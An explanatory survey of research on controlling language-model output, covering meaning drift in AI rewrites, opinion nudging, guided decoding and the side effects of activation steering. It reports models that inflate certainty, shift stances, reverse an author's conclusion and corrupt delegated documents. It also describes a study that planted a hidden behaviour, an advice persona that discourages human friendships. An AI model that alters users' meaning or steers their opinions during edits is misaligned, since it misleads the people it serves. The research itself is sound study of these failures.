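The evidence that the model had a clearer concept of toxicity is modest. Probes on a version trained with 25 per cent 4chan data were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those on the C4 model, though the number of very accurate heads grew more noticeably. The benchmarks suggest little damage to general abilities, but such a small model had few abilities to damage. All versions scored between 31 and 33 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 per cent. If a developer releases the weights of such a model, anyone can switch the steering off and get a more toxic model.

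The toxicity scores also come from Perspective, and Welbl and colleagues had found that its errors were concentrated on mentions of minorities. Li and colleagues list the 50 words and word fragments closest to each model's toxicity direction. The list for the C4 model includes "Gay", and the list for the model trained on 4chan includes "Jew" and "Jews" alongside "stupid" and "worst". Steering the 4chan model away from its toxicity direction could therefore make it avoid mentioning Jews as well as insulting them. Li and colleagues didn't measure the loss separately for text about different groups, so we don't know whether it does.

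## Do present language models keep the meaning when asked to change only the wording?

Someone who asks a language model to correct the grammar of an essay usually wants the essay to say exactly what it said before. Several studies from 2026 tested whether general-purpose models, rather than systems built for style transfer, can make such limited changes. The models mostly stayed on the subject and kept the main points, but they also made claims sound more certain, shifted opinions in consistent directions and made different people's writing more alike.

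### Comparing a model's edits with the author's own

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how models and people revise the same drafts. It uses 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student wrote a draft and revised it after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers then gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

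The models received five different instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph, or expand on its ideas. The paper calls rewriting at a similar length a "minimal edit", but the prompt did not ask the model to change as little as possible.

The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of pronouns, adjectives and other parts of speech by less than 5 per cent. When the models made general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent. They also used 37 to 54 per cent more positive words and 24 to 38 per cent more negative ones, so the essays became less personal and more emotional.

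Another measure compared the word frequencies of each draft and its revision on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no words in common). Most of the students' revisions scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed the essays least of the models, averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions exceeded 0.7.

To measure changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues turned each essay into an embedding and recorded how far revision moved that embedding. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a short distance in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, and nearly all in the same direction. This shows that the models revise differently from people, but it doesn't show that they changed the meaning, because embeddings also reflect style.

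The revisions are a good guide to what the students wanted, but a less reliable one to how much the essays needed to change, because a student in a hurry may ignore advice that a model would follow.

### Grammar edits and a reversed conclusion

The experts' comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that was given the comments and told to revise for grammar received conflicting instructions. When the researchers left the comments out, the shift from grammar edits fell by about two thirds, from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini.

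The models also changed the essays far less when told to revise only the grammar. Measured with a second embedding model, and again without comments, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, while rewriting at a similar length moved them by 0.347 and 0.240. The paper's claim that models significantly alter meaning even in grammar edits therefore rests mainly on prompts that also contained requests for other changes.

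An individual edit can contain a serious error even when the average shift is small. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for them. In a grammar edit, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, but dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. The original's grammar required none of these changes. The edit reverses the student's comparison, so the new premise no longer supports the conclusion.

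Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they support this with examples, not a count. A count of how many of the 86 essays changed conclusion under each instruction would be useful, because a reader can judge whether a conclusion has changed without an embedding.

### Writers who let the model write

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 used it lightly, for instance to look something up or get advice, and some refused to let it write anything. The other 27 had it generate much of their text.

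Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among the heavy users than in the control group, who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 per cent of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 51 per cent of the heavy users' essays would have been. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group.

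The trial assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model answer for them, in which case some of their essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though the light users would dilute any effect. The trial is also only indirect evidence about rewording, because heavy users let the model supply arguments as well as sentences.

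### Shifts of opinion on contested topics

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a stricter instruction to preserve the voice and meaning of the original text. The models included Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only one whose weights are not public. The models wrote social media posts from one-sentence arguments and improved existing Twitter posts. The arguments and Twitter posts covered 13 contested topics.

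The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For every topic they built five classifiers, each with a different embedding model. Each classifier compares a text's embedding with the average embedding of human texts in favour and the average of those against. The final score is an average of the five results that gives more weight to the more accurate classifiers. The bias is the improved post's score minus the original's, so a post that goes from 0.60 to 0.68 has moved 0.08 towards "in favour".

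The study used similar numbers of posts on each side of the question, so a model that only made every post more emphatic would push the two sides in opposite directions and leave the average bias near zero. The main analysis excluded rewrites that switched sides, since users would probably notice and reject them. Including them gave similar results.

When Gemma 3 rewrote Twitter posts to improve them, it shifted their stance towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic. In the other collection, models nudged texts in favour of gun control.

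To see whether the models were inserting their own opinions, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each one for a statement on each topic and scored it in the same way. The scores correlated positively with the biases in the edits, but the correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation. Atheism was an exception, because the models' statements favoured it but their edits moved posts against it. A developer therefore can't find out how a model will edit other people's opinions just by asking the model for its opinion.

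The shift towards both Clinton and Trump also suggests that political opinion does not fully explain the results. Polishing may make posts warmer, just as it added positive words to the students' essays, and a classifier based on embeddings could misclassify warmth as support. This might also explain the result for atheism, if many of the posts against it are warm expressions of faith.

The researchers checked their scores by adding ideological viewpoints to the instructions. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The scores therefore change with opinion, but they may also change with tone.

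### How small shifts could add up

A shift of a few hundredths would hardly matter in one post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a model of a social network to study what happens when many people read posts that have all moved the same way. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1, and repeatedly averages it with the opinions in other people's posts. The weight λ that people give to their original opinion represents their stubbornness. The AI system changes a posted opinion x to

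f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

where ν is the opinion towards which it pulls every post, and a smaller m means a stronger pull. If everyone is equally stubborn, everyone's posts pass through the system, and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, the population's average opinion eventually shifts by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the shift from editing everyone's original opinion once.

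Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, ν is 0.80 and m is 0.9. A single edit moves the average to 0.44. With λ = 0.3, the eventual shift is about 1.9 times as large, and the average settles near 0.48. With λ = 0.1, it is about 4.7 times as large, and the average settles near 0.59, which moves the population from leaning against something to leaning in favour of it. The shift grows because the edited posts influence people, who then write posts that start closer to ν before the system edits them again.

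The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with Gemma 3 editing the posts of 60 per cent of them. The long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times as large as the one-off shift. In these simulations, users who adopt the model apply it to every post and never undo its changes. The result shows that a small bias could grow considerably, but not that this has happened on any real platform.

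### Less variety in style

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts. They calculated each text's complexity from five measures, including the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words, and then used the variance to see how much the texts differed. If the variance falls, writers are becoming more alike, even if their prose becomes more complex on average.

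Variance declined among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts after ChatGPT's release. AI use predicted the decline for the stories and abstracts but not for the news articles. This is weak evidence that AI caused the decline, since the abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT.

The estimates of AI use are also uncertain, because they come from a detector called Binoculars. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) asked 23 models to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT was released. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, Binoculars missed more than two thirds of each model's rewrites.

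A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral prompts such as requests to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. The table gives the change in the variance of complexity, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model and instruction | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
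|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

The paper's summary gives the reduction as 21 to 50 per cent, but some of these results fall outside that range. Gemini Pro had reductions of 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and 18 per cent, which was. Llama 3 made the abstracts more varied when it corrected their grammar. Still, 11 of the 12 comparisons show a decline, so the general finding is sound for these models.

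Rewriting also made writers' traits harder to detect. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on human writing to predict traits such as gender, age and personality. On rewritten texts, the classifiers' accuracy scores fell by about six percentage points on average. Their errors also tended in particular directions. For example, they more often mistook Republican speakers in Congress for Democrats and younger speakers for older ones.

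The drop doesn't prove that the information is gone. A new classifier trained on the rewrites might recover more of it, as new probes did with representations that were thought to have had such information removed.

### Do "core content kept" and "meaning altered" conflict?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps the core content, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it alters the intended meaning. They disagree partly because they set different tasks. Sourati and colleagues asked models only for neutral rewording, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues also asked them to expand essays and usually gave them an expert's requests for improvement.

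The two groups also mean different things by keeping the content. Sourati and colleagues compared the embeddings of originals and rewrites, and 87 per cent of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four of them also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts, and the average was 2.97 on a three-point scale whose top score allowed minor differences. These checks show that a rewrite is about the same things and gives most of the same information. They are less suited to detecting a changed conclusion, and stories from a writing forum often draw no conclusion.

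A similarity score above 0.95 can't rule out a reversed claim, because Adeola's near-copies with one false fact scored even higher on another embedding model. The essay on self-driving cars could pass a test of core content and still misrepresent its author.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, shows how far the interpretation depends on the researcher. He used MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the embedding models that Abdulhai and colleagues had used, to compare personal stories with their rewrites. The similarity averaged between 0.84 and 0.90, against 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and he took this as confirmation that the models had changed form and not content. Abdulhai and colleagues took movement in the same kind of embedding as evidence of changed meaning. The measurements are compatible, since a rewrite can stay much closer to its source than to a random text and still move further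 than a human revision would. But neither result shows which claims survived.

One way to answer this question is to check one part of the meaning directly. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether paraphrases keep the original's level of certainty. In one example, a radiology report gives a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase states that the disease is the cause. Such a change could leave the topic and nearly all the words the same, yet a doctor might treat the patient differently because of it.

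Belem and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and lighter versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 to paraphrase scientific findings and to rewrite them as news. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each source with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and judged which sounded more certain. Between 37.5 and 64 per cent of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the source, as did up to 75 per cent of the news versions. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

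These percentages include slight changes, and certainty is partly a matter of opinion. Human annotators agreed only weakly, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the judging model matched their average view better than a typical annotator did. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in medical sentences. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of them after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. Instructions that addressed the problem reduced the changes but did not eliminate them.

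For ordinary rewording, the two conclusions are largely compatible. A rewrite can keep the core content, in Sourati and colleagues' sense, while changing how certain the author sounds, how strongly they hold an opinion or, occasionally, what they conclude. Style transfer requires more than keeping the core content, because an author's "may" is also part of the content unless the user has asked to change it.

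### Can writers edit their own style back in?

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked people to edit a model's draft to make it their own. The 81 participants in the analysis chose tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. For half of the tasks, they planned and wrote alone. For the other half, they supplied the details and edited a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini.

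The researchers compared the texts using style vectors from a model trained to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' unassisted writing by 0.55 standard deviations and away from the language model's writing by 0.41. The drafts also moved closer to each participant's own style than to other people's, so the edits did more than make them sound generally human.

But the edited texts remained 1.43 standard deviations closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. They also resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled the same person's unassisted writing. Subject matter may explain part of this gap, because each person's edited and unassisted texts responded to different tasks and style vectors can pick up topic as well as style.

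Participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone. They may have a broader idea of their own style than the vectors capture, or they may have stopped noticing phrases they would never have chosen themselves. Either way, a writer's approval doesn't guarantee that the style of the draft is gone.

### Do newer models make smaller changes?

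Several models in these studies are small or old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and the three that revised the students' essays were all lighter models. Van Nuenen used larger models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). He asked them to improve 300 personal stories, simply rewrite them, or improve them while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

All three models changed 13 selected features of style in the same direction. They used fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and common function words such as "the" and "of", and they used longer and more varied words. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32 per cent but did not change their direction.

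The models also used fewer causal words, such as "because", and more abstract language. Van Nuenen treats this as a change in how people narrate their experience. It could also remove content if a rewrite leaves out the narrator's explanation of why something happened.

The style that models share changes over time. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on one model's rewrites and tested them on another's. A detector trained on GPT-4o caught 99.5 per cent of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a model of the same period from a different company, but one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2 per cent of those by the later GPT-5.4. Writers who use different assistants may therefore sound alike at any one time, while their shared style changes as companies replace their models.

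Newer models can also make serious errors in longer jobs. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated editing work in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the documents' content. This work involved far more than rewording, so the figure doesn't measure the damage from polishing a paragraph once. The errors were severe but sparse, which makes them easy to miss.

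Computer code allows a clearer test of unnecessary editing, because researchers can know the smallest change that repairs a program. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its high setting repaired 82.3 per cent of the programs but made more than four times as much excess change as Claude Opus 4.7. Opus also repaired many of the programs, so a capable model can repair code without making so many unnecessary changes. Prose has no single smallest correct edit, so human revisions are useful for comparison.

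Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to edit more like people do. They observed that models often scatter their edits through a text and change its meaning, while people tend to make self-contained changes that preserve it. Their reward measures each edit's similarity to the original, its fluency and how closely it follows human editing patterns, along with the appropriateness of the whole argument. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were almost as appropriate as after a full rewrite. The model suggests changes to individual sentences, and the writer can accept or reject each one, so they can refuse an edit that reverses a claim.

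## Why does steering one attribute of a model's output move others?

A language model can also produce new text with a chosen attribute, as when a company wants all its chatbot's answers to be concise. These answers have no source text to be checked against, so researchers look for unintended changes in other attributes by comparing them with the answers the model gives without that control. They often find such changes. Some arise because attributes occur together in the model's training texts, and others because the directions that represent different attributes inside the model overlap.

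### Guided decoding

Guided decoding combines an ordinary language model with a classifier for the attribute. It rests on Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

Here p(x) is the language model's probability for a text x, and p(a | x) is the classifier's probability that x has the attribute value a. The sign ∝ means the products must be rescaled to add up to 1. The system applies the rule one word at a time, multiplying each candidate word's probability by the chance that a text continuing with that word will have the attribute.

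Suppose a model has written "The service was" and gives "slow" a probability of 50 per cent, "fine" 30 per cent and "great" 20 per cent. The classifier puts the chance of a positive review at 10 per cent after "slow", 50 per cent after "fine" and 90 per cent after "great". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18, which rescale to about 13, 39 and 47 per cent. The language model stays the same, and a user can steer a different attribute by switching classifiers.

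Four systems from 2019 to 2021 applied the rule differently. PPLM used the classifier's gradient to adjust the language model's activations before each word. GeDi replaced the classifier with a small language model that could generate text with either value of the attribute, and compared how probable each next word was under the two values. DExperts used two small models, one trained on text with the attribute and one on text without it, and raised the probability of words that were more likely under the first model than the second. FUDGE trained its classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the complete text would have the attribute.

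### Selecting polite texts or making texts polite

Even with a perfect classifier, using Bayes' rule to condition a model on one attribute also shifts any attributes correlated with it. Suppose half of all texts are polite, and 60 per cent of the polite texts contain a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 20 per cent of the impolite ones, so 40 per cent of all texts are hedged. A model that samples exactly from p(x | a), where a is "polite", will hedge 60 per cent of its texts. If someone instead rewrote all the original texts to be polite and changed nothing else, the share would stay at 40 per cent.

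The increase to 60 per cent follows correctly from the formula, which in effect selects the polite texts from everything the model might write, along with any other features common among those texts. Many systems make this selection stronger by raising p(a | x) to a power ω, as in the example about the word "gay" in the discussion of detoxification. If a crude classifier recognises politeness only by the hedges, ω = 2 raises the share of hedged texts to 77 per cent.

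Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, describe the difference in the language of causal inference. Let z be a confounder, something that influences both the attribute and the rest of the text. Selecting texts by their attribute gives

p(x | a) = Σ p(x | a, z) · p(z | a)

whereas intervening, which they write as do(a), gives

p(x | do(a)) = Σ p(x | a, z) · p(z)

Both sums run over the values of z. The second formula, known as backdoor adjustment, uses the confounder's overall distribution instead of its distribution among texts with the attribute.

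In the example, z could be the setting. Suppose half the texts are work emails and half are forum posts. Emails make up three quarters of the polite texts but a quarter of the impolite ones. Writers hedge in 80 per cent of emails and never in posts, regardless of politeness. Selecting polite texts then gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 60 per cent hedged texts, whereas intervening on politeness leaves the share of emails at half and gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent.

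This calculation assumes that politeness has no effect of its own on hedging. But "Could you perhaps move your car?" is polite partly because of "perhaps", and if this example is typical, an intervention that increases politeness should also raise the share of hedges. The percentages alone don't show which account is right.

To rewrite a text, Hu and Li estimate a counterfactual, which is what that text would have been if its attribute had been different. Their system infers z from the source text, then generates a new text from z and the new attribute value. This resembles the encoder and decoder of 2017, except that Hu and Li's model includes the confounder explicitly.

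In one of Hu and Li's examples, a model tends to write about nurses and yoga teachers when asked for a woman's biography, and about architects and attorneys when asked for a man's. Hu and Li report that their method reduces such biases and controls the attribute more accurately. The method needs labels for some variables related to the confounder, such as the type of food in a restaurant review, but only for 1 to 5 per cent of the texts. Somebody still has to guess which variables matter, because a correlation that nobody thought to label stays in the model.

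### Asking for a style

Most people control a model's style by asking for it, and that has side effects too. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined 127 papers on conversational agents and identified 12 styles that researchers often request in prompts. They asked GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B to answer users in each style, and had a judge compare every answer with one written without a style instruction.

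The judge, Qwen3-8B, rated concise answers more expert than neutral ones in only 25.6 per cent of comparisons, and more helpful in 23.2 per cent. Requests for efficiency also shortened answers but lowered the ratings less, to 37.8 per cent for expertise and 33.8 per cent for helpfulness. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, since a short answer has less room to display knowledge. Qwen3-8B is also a small model and may itself associate length with expertise.

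### How a steering vector works

Steering vectors act on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each word. To make one for politeness, a researcher collects polite and impolite examples, runs both through the model and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(polite activations) − mean(impolite activations)

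While the model writes, the system replaces each activation h at that layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α makes the text less polite. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) calls this method DiffMean and rescales v to length 1.

The difference between the averages contains everything that differs between the examples. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) names topic, writing style and length as things that can slip in this way. Suppose, as a simplification, that politeness adds a vector p to the activations and hedging adds a vector u. With hedges in 60 per cent of the polite examples and 20 per cent of the impolite ones, the difference is

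v = p + (0.6 − 0.2)u = p + 0.4u

Adding v therefore makes the model hedge as well. With matched pairs that differ only in politeness, u would cancel out.

To see the effect on another attribute, let w be a vector of length 1 whose product with the activation, w·h, measures how strongly the model represents that attribute. After steering, this reading is

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

so it moves by α(w·v). If v also has length 1, w·v is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With a cosine of 0.3 and α = 8, the reading for hedging rises by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, while a reading along v itself rises by 8. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use the same kind of measure. They take the change in activation, multiply it by the direction of each attribute that should stay the same, and average the squares of the results.

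The overlap between steering vectors depends on how they are found. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) extracted vectors for four values from Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,255 questions about climate. Vectors found by contrasting prompts that emphasised a value with neutral prompts overlapped by 0.70 to 0.85, while those taken from classifiers overlapped by less than 0.20. One likely reason is that every contrast subtracts the same neutral condition, so all the vectors include the effect that any non-neutral prompt has on the model.

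Less overlap doesn't necessarily make a better steering vector. Wu and colleagues found that directions from linear classifiers were among the best at detecting a concept but steered worse than DiffMean. A classifier needs only some sign that a text is polite, but pushing the model towards that sign may not make it write politely.

### Projecting out the overlap

The obvious remedy is to remove from v the part that points along w:

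v′ = v − (w·v)w

Because w·v′ = 0, steering with v′ doesn't change the reading for hedging at that layer. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, the reading along v rises by 0.91 instead of 1 for each unit of α, so α must increase from 8 to about 8.8 to have the same effect on politeness.

Hedging can still increase, because the calculation covers only one reading at one layer. Suppose politeness is the first coordinate of the activation and hedging the second. Adding 8 to the first doesn't change the second at that layer, but if a later layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, the reading for hedging rises by 4. A single vector w may also miss part of the attribute, just as linear concept erasure left information that nonlinear probes could find. Each new word also depends on the text already generated, so after "I was wondering whether", the model is likely to continue in the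 same cautious manner, whatever the steering vector contains.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested projection on associations they had planted. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. After training, the model did neither when asked ordinary questions. When the researchers added a steering vector for the rubber-duck manner, up to 70 per cent of the model's answers also discouraged human friendships.

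Removing the direction for discouraging friendship from the vector did not eliminate the unwanted behaviour, which still appeared in up to 60 per cent of answers. For two other characters, the same removal changed the highest rate from 60 to 70 per cent and from 90 to 80 per cent. The same steering had no such effect on a model that had not been given the documents. These are the highest rates from a search over layers and strengths, and the behaviour appeared in only part of that range, so they don't show how often an ordinary setting would produce it. But they do show that a model can connect two behaviours even when their steering vectors don't overlap.

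*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found something similar without planting anything. It steered five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The behaviours moved together even though the highest cosine similarity between any two steering vectors was 0.086.

### Can the overlap predict side effects?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours changed the others in a list of 67. They steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and had another model score each answer from 1 to 4 on every behaviour. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. These effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering with random vectors changed the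 scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular steering directions and not from disturbing the model in general.

In the same figures, many pairs show no detectable side effect, though the test could miss effects smaller than about 0.1 points. Some vectors were fairly specific. In the smaller Gemma model, steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine other behaviours, while steering initiative changed 36.

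The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, or 23 per cent with the best adjustment. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever of the two attributes is steered, while the side effects often differ. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of attributes with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

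Ong and colleagues better predicted whether steering would increase or decrease another behaviour by first estimating how the next few layers would transform the steering vector, then comparing the result with a probe for that behaviour. For the 10 per cent of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction of change right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. It needs no steered text, so a developer could use it to decide which behaviours to test first.

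About 64 per cent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. Initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help rose together while concision fell, or the reverse. This fits Cho and colleagues' finding that concise answers seem less expert, although differences in length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the side effects here.

Moving a model's activations in a straight line, by adding a vector, may be part of the reason other attributes change. The model turns its final activations into word probabilities with softmax, a nonlinear function. In an example from *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), adding a vector to replace male words with female ones also makes the unrelated word "friend" more probable. The paper proves that another way of moving the activations, dual steering, changes the target concept while changing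 the distribution over everything else, as the paper defines it, as little as possible.

### Is steering better than asking?

Wu and colleagues compared steering methods with prompts on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, its relevance to the user's instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a fluent answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

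Prompting averaged 0.894. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by training on examples, averaged 0.543, and DiffMean averaged 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features usable as steering vectors, reached 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that this result understated how well autoencoders can steer. With a better way of choosing and labelling features, the autoencoders came close to the 0.615 that LoRA fine-tuning had scored on the benchmark.

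For every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. Part of this loss comes from the task, because many of the concepts are topics instead of styles. An answer about cooking that has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge will go off topic.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the comparison to 23 methods and a wider range of side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and truthfulness. Some recent steering methods beat prompting on the AxBench score, but any that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. The table gives results for the smaller Gemma 2 model on 50 concepts. All changes are on scales from 0 to 2, and the last column averages over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

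| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A-PSR, which adjusts its strength from word to word, expressed the concept most strongly but lost over four times as much relevance as prompting did. DiffMean did worse than prompting in every column. Its gain was almost the same in the other languages as in English, but its loss of relevance more than doubled, so a developer who tests steering only in English could miss much of that loss.

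The average gives eleven side effects equal weight, so someone who cares about only one of them might rank the methods differently. Weak steering improved some of the other measures. Yang and colleagues found that these gains vanished or became losses when they reversed the vector, which suggests that the gains came from links between concepts. Both comparisons used small models from 2024. In the first, prompting worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one, but ReFT-r1 did not, so there is little reason to expect size alone to favour steering.

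### Side effects on bias, honesty and politics

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, tested five steering methods on small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They steered the models to invent fewer facts, to show less bias or to stop refusing requests, and then measured everything they had not meant to change. Their summary figure, which they call entanglement, is

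E = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

taken over all the datasets outside the steered area. Squaring keeps a rise in one score from cancelling a fall in another.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent whatever the researchers steered, so someone who checked only reasoning would have concluded that steering was safe. Social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, were the most vulnerable and worsened by up to 76 per cent. Steering models away from inventing facts also shifted the political opinions they agreed with, by as much as 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another.

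Conditional steering adds the steering vector only when a prompt resembles the cases it is meant for. This often reduced unintended changes to other attributes while keeping the intended effect. It worked poorly for bias because the test prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so the system steered when it shouldn't have.

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits, which researchers usually make by contrasting prompts that call for a trait with prompts for its opposite. In *PERSONA* (2026), these vectors were not quite orthogonal, and nervousness and carelessness were positively correlated. When the researchers steered only nervousness, carelessness also rose, but just 18 per cent as much.

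*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026) used persona vectors to suppress unwanted traits. Steering the models as they wrote brought these traits below 6 per cent, and answers remained coherent more than 89 per cent of the time, except when a Llama model was steered against inventing facts. Its coherence fell to 40 per cent at the strongest setting. The vectors also seemed partly entangled with refusals, which mostly made the models safer, but not for sycophancy in the Llama model. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

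### Steering several attributes at once

The simplest way to control two attributes is to add both steering vectors to the hidden state, giving h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂. If the vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, and both strengths are 8, the reading for each attribute rises by 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 10.4 instead of the intended 8. If the user wants more of the first attribute and less of the second, each reading moves in the intended direction by only 8 − 2.4 = 5.6.

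One can correct for this by solving for the strengths that produce the desired changes. Raising the first reading by 8 without changing the second requires strengths of about 8.8 and −2.6. With a cosine of 0.8, which is within the range of the overlapping climate directions, the strengths would be about 22 and −18. These vectors nearly cancel, but the remaining push is still much bigger than before, and strong steering tends to harm fluency and relevance.

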